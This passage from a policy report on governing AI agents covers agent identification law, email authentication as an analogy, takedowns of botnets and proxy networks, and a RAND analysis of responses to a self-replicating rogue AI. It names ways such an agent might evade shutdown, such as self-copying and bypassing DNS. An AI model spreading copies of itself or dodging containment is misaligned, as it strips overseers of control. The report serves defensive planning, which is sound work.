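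Existing laws require much less. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to design AI systems so that people who deal directly with them know they are AI, unless this is obvious. A California law in force since 2019 bans using undisclosed bots to mislead people into a purchase or a vote. Neither law requires an agent to name its operator or present a credential to a website. Otsuka and colleagues found no federal law on AI identity in the United States as of April 2026. China may go further, because a 2026 guide from its internet regulator calls for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer, abilities and certification.

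### Amazon and the agents that would not identify themselves

American courts have begun to decide whether existing law lets a website keep out an agent that doesn't identify itself. Perplexity's Comet browser has an AI assistant that can shop for its user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use Amazon's store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon identify and block the assistant. Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Amazon won an order barring the assistant from its site while the case continued.

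On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court cancelled that order. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026). The Knight First Amendment Institute, which had argued for this result in a brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, welcomed the ruling in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*.

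The court left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported. But the ruling is narrow because it depends on how Comet works, and an agent that contacted Amazon from its developer's own servers might lose. The court also said that Amazon could still enforce its terms of service as a contract.

Amazon has since relied on that route. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The evening before, it had begun blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Meta had already said that Muse can't see people's passwords.

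The block shows that a large company can sometimes recognise an undeclared agent, at least when many people use the same one. A single self-hosted agent with unusual software would be harder to spot. Amazon can sue Perplexity, negotiate with Meta or close a customer's account, but a contract is of little use against someone who opened an account under a false name. Under the court's reasoning, a person who runs an open-weight agent in their own browser is also the one accessing the site, so hacking law may not let Amazon force that agent to identify itself.

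### The privacy objection

Requiring every agent to identify itself could expose a great deal about its user. Flanagan contrasts a record that someone visited several airlines' websites with a record that they told an agent to find a cheap flight suited to a medical condition, in time for a job interview that their employer must not discover. If the agent presented the same identifier to the airline, the clinic and the recruiter, anyone who combined their records could piece together these details. Chan and colleagues add that losing anonymity can endanger people whom others want to find, and discourage whistleblowers.

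One reply is to prove that a person exists without revealing who they are. Chan and colleagues cite Adler and colleagues' 2024 proposal for personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, would check that someone is a real person and give them one credential. The person's device could then prove to a website that it holds a valid credential without showing the credential itself. Each site would see a different pseudonym, so two sites couldn't match their records, and the issuer wouldn't learn where the person had used the credential.

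For agents, the main benefit of these credentials would be to limit how many each person could run. A forum could allow each person five agents and permanently ban that person's pseudonym if one of the agents harassed people. The person couldn't get a new pseudonym by opening another email account. But people could sell, lend or steal credentials. A credential also wouldn't show what an agent intended to do, or give the police a name if the agent did serious harm.

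With a sealed identity record, a trusted intermediary verifies an agent's operator and keeps the name, while websites see only a reference number. The intermediary could issue a different number for each site to prevent tracking. It would open the record only under set conditions, such as a court order, which would help investigators find the operator after an agent causes harm.

That protection depends on the intermediary and on the law that governs it. A hacker could expose millions of operators at once, and a government could order the intermediary to name the government's critics. Chan and colleagues leave open who should be able to request a name, and accept that identity binding won't suit every use of agents. The amount of identification could depend on what the agent is trying to do. An agent that reads public pages would need no credential, one that posts on a forum could carry proof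 of personhood, and one that rents servers or moves large sums could have a sealed record. Hosting companies and banks, which already have the names of many of their customers, would then be the main users of sealed records.

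## Email authentication and the partial containment of spam

Email is a long-running test of whether companies can police an open network. Anyone may set up a mail server and write to strangers, just as anyone may run an open-weight agent. Spam made up 45 percent of all email in 2025, according to Kaspersky's *Spam and phishing in 2025*, but email companies keep most of it out of people's inboxes without governments having to license senders.

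### Why anyone could claim any address

Email travels between servers over SMTP, a protocol from 1982. Free Software Magazine's *The history and future of SMTP* says that SMTP's emphasis on reliability over security was reasonable at the time and was one reason so many people adopted it.

To deliver a message, the sending server gives the receiving server a return address, the recipient's address and then the message. The message has its own From line, which is the one the recipient sees. SMTP does not require the sender to own the return address or the From address, or the two to match. Similarly, a post office delivers a letter without checking the return address on the envelope or the name on the letterhead.

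In *SMTP*, a revision of the email standard, Klensin (2008) acknowledged that even "fairly casual users" could deceive a recipient about who sent a message. Klensin still opposed making sender addresses harder to set, because people have good reasons to send mail for others, as an assistant does for a manager. The standard lets a server refuse mail for any technical or operational reason that makes sense to its owner, but Klensin warned that if owners used this freedom too much, people could no longer count on email reaching everyone.

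### Three checks on the sender

Three later standards let a receiving server check a message against information that a domain's owner publishes in the domain-name system.

With SPF (Sender Policy Framework), a domain's owner publishes a list of the network addresses of servers that may send the domain's mail. The receiver looks up the domain in the return address and checks whether the connecting server is on the list. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, explains that the owner must also state that no other server has permission. Without that statement, a receiver can confirm the listed servers but can't tell whether an unlisted server has permission.

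With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's server uses a secret key to compute a signature from the message, and the domain's owner publishes the matching public key under the domain. If anyone changes the signed text on the way, the signature no longer matches. *DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) Signatures* (Crocker, Hansen and Kucherawy, 2011) describes a system with no central authority to approve keys, so strangers can still write to each other. The signing domain doesn't have to match the domain in the From line.

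Neither check covers the From address, which is the one the recipient reads. DMARC fills that gap. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026) requires alignment, meaning that a message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one in the From line. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for how receivers handle messages that fail. "None" expresses no preference, "quarantine" means the owner considers them suspicious, and "reject" means the owner considers them invalid. Owners can also ask receivers for reports on mail that uses their domain.

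Suppose the furniture company from the earlier fraud example buys timber from a supplier whose domain is oakmill.example. The company receives two invoices with accounts@oakmill.example in the From line. The supplier sent one, and a fraudster's agent sent the other from a rented server.

| Check | Genuine invoice | Forged invoice |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | The server is on the supplier's list, so the message passes | The server isn't on the supplier's list; the message can pass only for a domain the fraudster controls |
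| DKIM | The signature matches the supplier's public key, so the message passes | The fraudster lacks the supplier's secret key and can sign only for another domain |
| DMARC | The domain that passed matches the From line, so the message passes | No domain that passed matches the From line, so the message fails |
| Result | The message goes on to the content filters | The email provider considers the supplier's preference and its own evidence |

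If the supplier's preference is "reject", the furniture company's email provider will probably refuse the forged invoice. If it is "none", the provider can rely only on its other filters.

Herr and Levine tell receivers not to reject a message solely because the domain's owner asked them to, since genuine mail can fail too. For example, a clerk may receive a supplier's invoice through a university alumni address. The university's server forwards the invoice but isn't on the supplier's list of permitted servers, so SPF fails. The DKIM signature usually survives forwarding, but a mailing list that adds a footer can break it. Herr and Levine concede that few receivers make allowances for this. Mailing-list software now changes the From line so that its messages pass.

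### Fraud from a verified domain

A DMARC pass shows that the domain's owner authorised the message, but not whether the owner is honest. The fraudster can register a similar domain, such as oakmill-billing.example, and send messages from it that can pass all three checks. Herr and Levine place lookalike domains outside DMARC's scope, along with misleading display names, such as "Oakmill Accounts" beside an unrelated address. If the fraudster takes over the supplier's real mailbox, the supplier's own server will sign the fraudulent invoice.

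Authentication helps against spammers mainly by making reputation more reliable. Kitterman expects a domain's reputation to be more accurate than a network address's, because domains change less often. If a thousand people mark authenticated messages from a domain as spam, the receiver can lower that domain's reputation without punishing a company whose name was forged.

The spammer can buy another domain, which cost less than a dollar when Levchenko and colleagues studied the trade. But a new domain has no record of sending legitimate mail, and receivers can limit how much mail they accept from it until it has one. The spammer then has to keep paying for domains and waiting until each can send mail in volume.

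### Barriers that don't depend on identity

Mail servers pass email to one another through port 25, a numbered channel for network connections. Many internet providers block their home customers' outgoing connections on this port because malicious software has turned large numbers of home computers into spam senders. Customers can still send ordinary email, since their mail programs log in to an email company through a different port.

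Some receivers add a similar barrier. Under Microsoft's *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines*, Outlook.com may refuse connections from dynamic addresses, which can change and which internet providers often give to homes. It also requires a sending server to have a reverse DNS record, which links its network address to a name.

These barriers work whether a person, a virus or an agent is sending the mail. An agent on a home computer will usually have to send mail through an account with an email company, which can limit the number of messages or close the account.

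Content filters then check links, attachments, wording and whether many similar messages are arriving elsewhere. In October 2023, Google said that Gmail's defences stopped more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day, as SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. At that rate, up to 15 million a day could still reach inboxes.

### Rules set by the largest receivers

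For years, senders lost little by ignoring email authentication. Google began to change that in 2022, when it required some form of authentication for mail sent to Gmail addresses. According to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, the number of unauthenticated messages reaching its users then fell by 75 percent.

Google's stricter rules for bulk senders took effect in February 2024. Its *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must authenticate their mail, avoid sending unwanted messages and make it easy to unsubscribe. In November 2025, Google began to enforce the rules more strictly, including by permanently rejecting messages.

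Yahoo introduced similar rules in 2024 but did not set a fixed number of messages that makes someone a bulk sender. Mailgun reported that Marcel Becker of Yahoo advised any organisation that regularly sends mass messages to consider itself one. Microsoft followed on 5 May 2025 with rules for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day to Outlook.com. It first moved messages that failed to junk folders and announced that it would later reject them. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* now explains the rejection notice.

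Senders complied because they needed to reach these companies' users. The main American law on commercial email, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, bans misleading sender information but doesn't require SPF, DKIM or DMARC. The Internet Engineering Task Force moved DMARC onto its formal standards track only on 20 May 2026, according to *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026), more than two years after Google and Yahoo required it of bulk senders.

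Requiring DMARC has worked well for governments' own domains. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) reports that more than 95 percent of government domains adopted it in countries that made it mandatory, including the United States and Britain, compared with about 12 percent in Chile, which only advises its agencies to use it.

Many other senders reacted quickly to the 2024 rules. Valimail, a company that sells email authentication, counted 2.5 million domains that newly published authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of that year. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* also cites Google's own figures of a 65 percent fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users and 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024.

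That reduction in unauthenticated mail equals about 5 percent of the unwanted mail that Gmail would block in a year at its 2023 rate. But the two figures measure different things, because unauthenticated mail includes legitimate newsletters from senders who had never set up SPF, and the count falls whenever a spammer starts to authenticate.

### Adoption without enforcement

SPF was already common before the bulk-sender rules. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025) found it on 60 percent of domains in a May 2023 list of the million most popular, and on 79 percent of those set up to receive mail.

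DMARC has spread more slowly, and many domain owners who publish a DMARC record don't ask receivers to act on failures. Chenard's *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* covers the most popular domains. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* uses a list of a million domains, and DMARCguard's *State of Email Authentication 2026* (2026) goes much further down the rankings. Eagle Country's *New Report DMARC Adoption Surges but Most Domains Still Don't Enforce Protection* gives figures from the company EasyDMARC.

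| Source and date | Domains examined | Publish DMARC | Publish "quarantine" or "reject" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chenard, August 2026 | 99,300 of the top 100,000 | 58% | 37% |
| Berezin, July 2026 | Top million | 46% | 22% |
| EasyDMARC in Eagle Country, early 2026 | Top 1.8 million | 52% | 23% |
| DMARCguard, 2026 | 5.5 million | 30% | 13% |

Both percentages are shares of all the domains examined. The number of domains with DMARC records in EasyDMARC's list rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 937,931 in early 2026. In Berezin's data, however, the share of DMARC publishers that enforced it fell by 0.44 percentage points in the thirty days before the July scan.

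The most common record in that scan, which 58,064 domains published identically, contains only the preference "none". It gives no address for reports, so the owner learns nothing about who is using the domain. Berezin attributes such records to the 2024 rules, which required bulk senders to have a DMARC record but not to choose "quarantine" or "reject". If websites demanded an agent credential without checking what it proved, operators could comply just as minimally.

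Counting domains may understate how much mail is protected, because a large bank sends far more mail than a small club. Eagle Country reports that 95 percent of Fortune 500 companies have valid DMARC records, though a valid record can have a policy of "none".

### A smaller share of spam and continuing fraud

Kaspersky's earlier annual reports put spam at about 72 percent of email in 2012 and 46 percent in 2021. The bulk-sender rules therefore can't have caused most of the fall to 45 percent, which came before them. Spammers also faced other pressures, including the shutdown of hosts they relied on and the closure of bank accounts that took payments for the goods they advertised. Spam's share of all email also doesn't measure how much reaches people, because filters act after it is sent.

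Fraud has not fallen in the same way. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 191,561 complaints about phishing and spoofing in 2025, more than about any other type of crime. It also received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise, which includes frauds like the forged invoice. IC3 put the losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, up from about $2.8 billion in 2024. The average loss per complaint was roughly $120,000.

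These figures don't show that authentication failed, since losses might have been higher without it, but they are consistent with its known limits. A criminal who wants one $40,000 payment can pass authentication by using a lookalike domain or a hijacked mailbox, and needs to send only a few messages, so filters have little data for detecting the fraud.

### The cost to small mail servers

In 2016, 44.6 percent of the popular domains that accept mail ran their own mail server. By July 2026 only 22.4 percent did, according to Berezin, while Google and Microsoft received mail for 38.6 percent. Authentication rules are only one possible reason for the decline, which began long before 2024. Hosted email also saves customers a lot of work.

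Independent operators face extra difficulty, however. Berezin describes filters that suit the largest providers and make it hard for a new server to get its mail accepted at scale. Sean Kamath, who runs servers for fewer than ten family domains, replied to Berezin's article that Google usually marked their mail as spam and Hotmail claimed they were on a block list. Berezin answered that the list was probably Microsoft's own and that appeals sometimes get no answer or a canned reply.

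Larger senders can have problems too. One commented on Microsoft's *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* that Outlook.com had blocked business-critical mail that passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Another user suggested that the domains might not be aligned. In a Mailgun survey, 36.9 percent of senders were not familiar with the 2024 rules.

As fewer companies receive more of the mail, each company's mistakes affect more people. Berezin warns that an outage or a filter change at Google or Microsoft now affects much of the email system at once.

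### How far the comparison with agents holds

Web Bot Auth signs an agent's requests much as DKIM signs an email. New identities are easy to get in both systems, so a signature is useful mainly once its domain has a reputation. Denton's premises help show where the similarity ends.

Denton's first premise is that agents need shared services. Email meets this condition unusually well because Google's servers must accept a message before it can reach a Gmail inbox. Google can therefore judge a spammer by the messages that do the harm. An agent can act through many protocols, and a different company watches each one, so the agent's bank may see only a payment.

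The second premise, concentration, holds for some services. Card networks and the largest cloud companies could set terms for agents as Google did for bulk senders. Most websites could not, because they compete too closely for customers. A security firm that screens visitors for many websites would be better placed to set terms, though those websites would still want to admit buyers.

The comparison with email is weakest when it comes to recognizing agents. Almost every email has a domain on its From line, so the receiver can check whether that domain authorized the message, and the check is the same whether a person or a program wrote it. An unsigned agent visiting a website gives the site no such identity to check, and the site may mistake it for a person.

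DMARC has no close counterpart for agents. It lets a company ask receivers to reject mail that misuses its domain name. The company could likewise ask websites to refuse agents that falsely claim to represent it, but if an agent doesn't claim to represent anyone, there is no domain owner to make that request.

The last premise, that obstacles are worthwhile even when they don't stop everyone, fits spam very well. Suppose a spammer sends a million messages, and one in every 10,000 that reach an inbox earns $20. Without filters, the spammer earns $2,000. If filters stop 99.9 percent of the messages, expected earnings fall to $2, which is probably less than the cost of sending them. But if agents make 1,000 attempts to break into hospitals and defences stop 99.9 percent, one attempt still succeeds on average, and it could shut down a hospital.

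Email companies also had time to learn. The first published standard for SPF appeared in 2006, 18 years before Google's and Yahoo's bulk-sender rules. Meanwhile, users marked vast numbers of messages as spam, which helped companies train their filters, and a mistake usually meant a few wasted seconds or a lost newsletter. Companies that police agents may have less time, and some of their mistakes will do far more harm.

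The bulk-sender rules are most useful as a model for policing harmful activities that need volume, such as posting fake reviews or sending fraudulent messages to thousands of people. An online marketplace could require a signature from any account that contacts more than 100 sellers a day. An agent looking for one camera lens would never reach that limit. A fraudster's agent would have to sign, send fewer messages or spread them over many accounts. Each extra account would cost money and give the marketplace another chance to notice the pattern.

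## Network access, takedowns and disconnection

Gmail's rules for bulk senders keep unwanted mail out, but they leave the sender's machine connected to the internet. Network companies can cut off an address, a website or a whole machine, whatever the agent on it is doing, though broader cutoffs also block more harmless traffic.

| Measure | Who can order it | Typical speed | What else it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
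| Suspend an account | The service, under its own terms; sometimes a court | Minutes after the decision | The customer's lawful use of the service |
| Block an address | Any website or network, for its own traffic; in some countries a court or regulator | Minutes | Other people who share the address |
| Seize a domain | A court with authority over the registrar, or over the registry that runs an ending such as .com | Days or weeks to get the order, then hours | Other pages and email under the same name |
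| Remove a server | The hosting company, or police with a warrant | Hours with a willing host; often months if police need another country's help | Other customers on the same machine |
| Cut off a hosting company | The networks that connect it to the internet; sometimes a court | Hours once they agree, but agreement can take years | All the company's lawful customers |
| Disconnect a region | A government with legal power over its telecom companies | Hours | Payments, hospital systems and nearly everything else online |

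An operator can cheaply replace an account, an address or a domain, so investigators are often tempted to turn to the options lower in the table. The evidence on takedowns shows how much they gain from this.

### Spam before and after McColo

McColo was a Californian hosting company whose customers included the controllers of six major botnets. A botnet is a group of hijacked computers that take orders from a controller, in this case mostly orders to send spam. Complaints to McColo achieved nothing. In November 2008, the Washington Post showed the results of an investigation to the two networks that connected McColo to the internet, Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric. Both dropped McColo, and it went offline on 11 November, according to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*

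The hijacked computers were still infected, but they no longer received commands. Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* estimated that attempts to deliver spam fell by about 60 percent. Other estimates ranged from 5 to 90 percent, probably because some companies counted only the spam that got past their first filters, which already stopped most botnet mail. Clayton examined a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. On some days before the disconnection, it rejected 900,000 messages to addresses that didn't exist, compared with about 50,000 a day afterwards.

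On 15 November, a reseller connected McColo to another network, Telia. The botnets began sending spam again, and Telia cut the connection within hours. By then, some of the controllers were moving to Russia. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009), citing Google's figures, reported that spam started to rise two weeks after the disconnection and took four months to recover fully.

If spam fell by 60 percent for two weeks and then rose steadily to its old level over the rest of the four months, the disconnection prevented about 40 days' worth of spam. That is a substantial effect for decisions by two companies, but Spamhaus and others had warned about McColo for several years before anyone acted.

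The disconnection worked because a few servers controlled hundreds of thousands of computers. Self-hosted agents don't need a central controller, so cutting off one hosting company would stop only the copies running on its machines.

### Sanctions on hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies, known as bulletproof hosts, attract criminals by promising to ignore complaints. If the networks that connect such a host won't drop it, a government can sanction the host, which bars businesses under that government's authority from dealing with it. The host can then lose its network connections, payment accounts and suppliers.

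In February 2025, the United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian host that had rented servers to users of the LockBit ransomware. Dutch police announced a day later that they had taken 127 of its servers offline. In July, the US Treasury sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza Group. Aeza moved its network addresses to a company registered in Britain, and the Treasury did not sanction that company until November.

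A host can change its name and paperwork faster than a government can prepare a new sanctions listing. Sanctions are therefore more useful for making the hosts they target expensive and unreliable than for removing a particular agent quickly. Unlike identity checks on every cloud customer, they also don't burden the customers of ordinary hosts.

### Repeated takedowns of paid attack sites

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker floods a target with traffic until it can't respond to anyone else. Websites called booters sell these attacks, often for about $20 a month. Their customers include teenagers who want to disconnect opponents from an online game or disrupt a school exam.

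In December 2018, police seized the domains of 15 booters. One of the services had already registered a spare domain, which ranked among the world's million most popular sites three days after the seizure, according to APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020).

American, British and Dutch police began a larger campaign four years later. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues measured its effects in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025). Some of them had helped the police choose targets, and they could count visitors to the seized domains because they hosted the page those visitors saw. They also compared four separate records of attacks.

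| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, including nine seized before |
| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Effect on attacks worldwide | A fall of 20–40%, lasting six weeks at most | No clear effect |

Even the temporary fall in attacks may overstate what the police achieved, because attacks often decline around Christmas. The fall was statistically clear across all the records only for the type of attack that booters commonly sell. One security company counted about 100,000 such attacks per week before the first seizures and 70,000 per week after them.

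The booters themselves suffered more lasting damage. Their new domains drew 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors than the old ones, and 23 of the 48 services seized in the first wave never returned. But the two largest services, which by their own count carried out more than half of all attacks, survived both waves, and new services opened. Vu and colleagues conclude that shutting down booters may not be enough while customers still want attacks.

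The services that returned also became harder to seize. American registrars handled 43 of the 49 domains in the first wave and 9 of the 13 in the second. The operators of the nine services seized twice typically had a new site running an hour after they registered its domain.

Advertising was a much cheaper way to discourage customers. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google advertisements warning people who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising. The apparent effect vanished soon after the advertisements ended.

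*Taking Down Booters* (Light Blue Touchpaper, 2025) suggests that police should aim to keep the booter market unstable, so that it loses its casual customers and serves only a few committed criminals. The same aim would suit websites that sell the use of harmful agents, but it would do little against an operator who already has the model and doesn't need a seller.

### Traffic through other people's homes

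Blocking an IP address works best when only the attacker uses it. A residential proxy network sells access to other people's IP addresses. Its software runs on millions of phones, televisions and streaming boxes and relays each customer's traffic through one of them. The traffic then appears to come from an ordinary household, even if an agent in a data centre sent it.

Some people agree to share their connection in return for payment. Others share it unknowingly because they bought a device with the software already installed or downloaded an app that concealed it (Google, 2026).

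Suppose an online shop allows each IP address five failed logins an hour. An attacker who spreads guesses across 100,000 addresses can try 500,000 passwords an hour without breaking the limit. The shop could block each address after an attack, but the attacker would already be using a different one, and the block might shut out the household that uses the address.

*The Invisible Army* covers 4 billion connections that GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks, recorded over 90 days. Home internet service accounted for 39 percent of the IP addresses, and 78 percent of those home addresses disappeared before any reputation system could flag them.

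In January 2026, Google took legal action to seize domains that controlled the devices in IPIDEA, one of the largest residential proxy networks. It also used Android's built-in protections to defend users' devices, according to Reuters' *Google disrupts large residential proxy network* (2026). In one week that month, Google had seen more than 550 criminal and espionage groups using IPIDEA's addresses (Help Net Security, *Google disrupts proxy network used by 550+ threat groups*).

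IPIDEA was working again within hours of Google's action against it. Lumen's *symbiotic parasites the modern proxy ecosystem*, based on traffic the company sees as a network operator, estimates that IPIDEA lost about a third of its traffic and a quarter of its devices. The network stayed smaller for months, but by early July it had more devices than before Google acted. Another network, G3Proxy, moved most of its control servers from the United States to Chinese addresses about a month after the action against IPIDEA.

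Proxy companies recover quickly partly because they share devices. IPinfo's *Inside the Residential Proxy Underground* found that about nine in ten of IPIDEA's addresses also appeared in competitors' networks. A company that loses its devices can buy access to a competitor's and keep serving its customers.

On 2 July, Google, the FBI and other partners acted against a second large network, NetNut. Layer3 Intel's *Measuring the NetNut takedown* found that the number of NetNut addresses visible each hour fell by 99.9 percent, with most of the drop occurring in about 60 hours. However, 79 percent of the addresses seen on NetNut in its last two days appeared on other proxy networks within two weeks. In a comparable period in June, before the takedown, the figure was 86 percent.

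Layer3 Intel estimates that the action removed about 1 million addresses from all proxy networks, beyond the number that would normally have disappeared. That is about 3 percent of the 33 million addresses NetNut used in its final month. Layer3 Intel has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data about such networks, but its comparison with June is a sensible way to separate the takedown's effect from ordinary turnover. Although NetNut lost nearly all its capacity, its customers could still rent many of the same household connections elsewhere.

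Removing the proxy software from devices would do more lasting good, because no company could then resell access to them. Android automatically disabled apps that contained NetNut's code, but this protection covers only devices that Google has certified, and some cheap streaming boxes run uncertified versions of Android.

### Three extreme responses to a spreading agent

All these measures assume someone can identify the account, server or company to act against. If copies of an agent were running on machines around the world, a government might consider acting on everything at once. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three ways to do this. Vermeer assumed the agent posed an imminent and catastrophic threat, and chose options that the United States could conceivably use alone and at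 short notice.

The first option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, producing electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics and power lines below. Covering the mainland United States with strong pulses would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. The agent's computers might still survive, since a windowless building with metal walls cuts the strength of the field inside to about a tenth. The pulses might also disable the power grid, which people would need to respond to the agent. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

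The second option is to shut down the internet so that the agent can't spread or coordinate its copies. Vermeer considers three parts of the network that a government might attack.

The internet consists of many separate networks that announce to each other which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these routing announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. To make this happen, the US government would need to control nearly all of those networks at once, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems might also reverse the change automatically, and a capable agent could find routes through smaller networks.

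Shutting down the domain-name system could hurt the defenders more than the agent, because people rely on names far more than software does. Twelve organisations operate the 13 root servers at the top of the system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States, which makes the system look easier to control. But the servers have nearly 2,000 copies around the world, and other computers store the answers they receive, so most lookups would keep working for about a day after a shutdown. An agent could also avoid lookups altogether by saving the numerical addresses of the machines it needs.

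A government could also disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic. There are more than 1,000 of these exchanges, but closing the largest 10 to 20 and cutting key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic. Satellites and private cables between companies would still work. Destroying enough exchanges to isolate the agent's copies would require cooperation from many countries and thousands of workers.

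Any successful internet shutdown would also disrupt payments, emergency services and industrial control systems. It would leave every self-hosted copy of the agent running, and people would have to find those copies without the internet.

Vermeer's third option is to release other software against the agent. One version, which Vermeer calls "digital vermin", would copy itself onto the same machines and use up their computing power. Another would find copies of the agent and delete them. This second program could run on whole data centres, while the agent might have to rely on stolen machines. But nobody has built such a tool, and its makers might lose control of it too, because it would need to break into computers and act with considerable independence.

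Vermeer finds this last option more promising than the other two but considers none of them reliable. He concludes that prevention and planning before a crisis are essential. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre. Its negative assessment therefore applies to global action by one country, and doesn't show that many smaller actions would fail.

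### Containing a worm while the internet stays on

Security teams have long dealt with programs that copy themselves. They fix the flaw that lets the program in, change stolen or weak passwords, and ask network companies to cut off infected machines. Each measure makes it harder for the program to spread, and together they can reverse its growth.

Suppose each copy of an agent starts three more before someone removes it. If owners patch half of the machines it could infect, that number falls to 1.5 and the agent still spreads. If hosting companies then find and remove copies in half the time, it falls to 0.75 and each generation is smaller than the last, so a thousand copies would become about 56 after ten generations. In this example, stopping the spread takes both measures but doesn't require anyone to disconnect a lawful machine.

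The Conficker worm is a good test of this approach. It began spreading in November 2008 through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed a month earlier. Millions of computers still lacked the fix, and a later version of the worm also guessed weak passwords. Each infected computer generated 250 domain names a day and checked them for new instructions.

In early 2009, Microsoft, security firms and the organisations that manage domain names formed a group to register or block those names before the worm's creators could use them. The creators responded with a version that generated 50,000 names a day. The group then got help from the registries of more than 100 national domain endings. Infected computers could also pass updates to each other, so the creators still reached some of them. However, the creators never used the whole botnet for a major attack and eventually abandoned it.

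Cleaning the computers took far longer. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten reported in 2015 that nearly a million machines were still infected six years after defenders had taken control of the domain names. National centres set up to help people remove infections had made no visible difference. Many owners had no reason to notice a worm that no longer did anything.

Police have since removed some infections remotely. In August 2023, the FBI took over the servers that controlled the Qakbot botnet, which had infected more than 700,000 computers, and used them to send the infected machines a program that uninstalled the malware. A court had authorised the operation, so the FBI didn't have to wait for each owner to act.

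Conficker and Qakbot both relied on outside servers for instructions, and defenders used this against them. A self-hosted agent does not need such servers, and it might change its methods when defenders block one of them. Defenders would therefore have to rely more on patching machines, changing passwords and having hosting companies remove copies of the agent. These measures could still contain an agent that spreads slowly or can run only on certain machines, such as those with a suitable GPU.

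The main difficulty is responding quickly enough. Palisade's agents could copy themselves within an hour, whereas the networks that connected McColo took years to act on warnings about it. Hosting companies could save time by agreeing beforehand whom to contact, what evidence justifies an immediate suspension, and how to tell each other which flaw an agent is exploiting. Vermeer likewise argues that planning before a crisis could allow quick local and national responses instead of a global shutdown.

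## Tracing an agent to an accountable person

Cutting off a machine stops the agent running on it, but the operator can start another agent somewhere else. To prevent that, or to make someone pay for the damage, investigators need to find a person or company accountable for the agent. They have to establish which agent acted, who operated it and who is liable for what it did.

Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. A shop's records may prove that the same agent placed fifty fraudulent orders but not show who ran it. Even if police find the operator, a court may decide that the operator took reasonable care and owes nothing. A company may have to pay for harm caused by an agent that none of its managers knew about.

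### The evidence and who holds it

The companies that provided services to the agent or its target hold most of the evidence, and they usually name a customer only when the law requires it. The table outlines American practice.

| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can establish | How an investigator gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network addresses and connection times | The target, and the internet or cloud company that assigned the address | Which machine acted, and which customer was using it | The target can share its own logs; the company usually wants a subpoena or court order |
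| Accounts | Email companies and other platforms | Which account acted, and the phone number and logins connected to it | A subpoena for basic details, and generally a warrant for private messages |
| Payments | Banks, card companies and digital-currency exchanges | Who paid for a machine or received the proceeds | A subpoena or court order, though anyone can read a public blockchain |
| Signing keys | The website that checked the signature, and whoever issued the credential | Which key holder made a request | The website's consent, and perhaps a court order for the holder's name |
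| Log of requests to a hosted model | The model's provider | What the operator asked for, what the model replied, and which account paid | A subpoena for account details, and often a warrant for the text |
| The agent's own logs and instruction files | The operator | Whether the operator ordered the act | The operator's cooperation, a search warrant, or a court order in a lawsuit |

A subpoena is a formal demand for evidence, while a warrant requires a judge to find good reason to suspect a crime. A private victim who doesn't know the operator's name can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court for permission to subpoena a platform. Courts often want evidence that the claim has merit before letting a plaintiff identify an anonymous writer. A platform abroad may have deleted its logs by the time the request arrives.

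Investigators usually have to connect several of these records. An abusive post leads to an account, the account to a login address, the address to a rented machine, the machine to a payment card, and the card to a person. If each step succeeds 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the whole chain succeeds 33 percent of the time. A second, independent chain with the same odds would raise the chance of finding the person to 55 percent.

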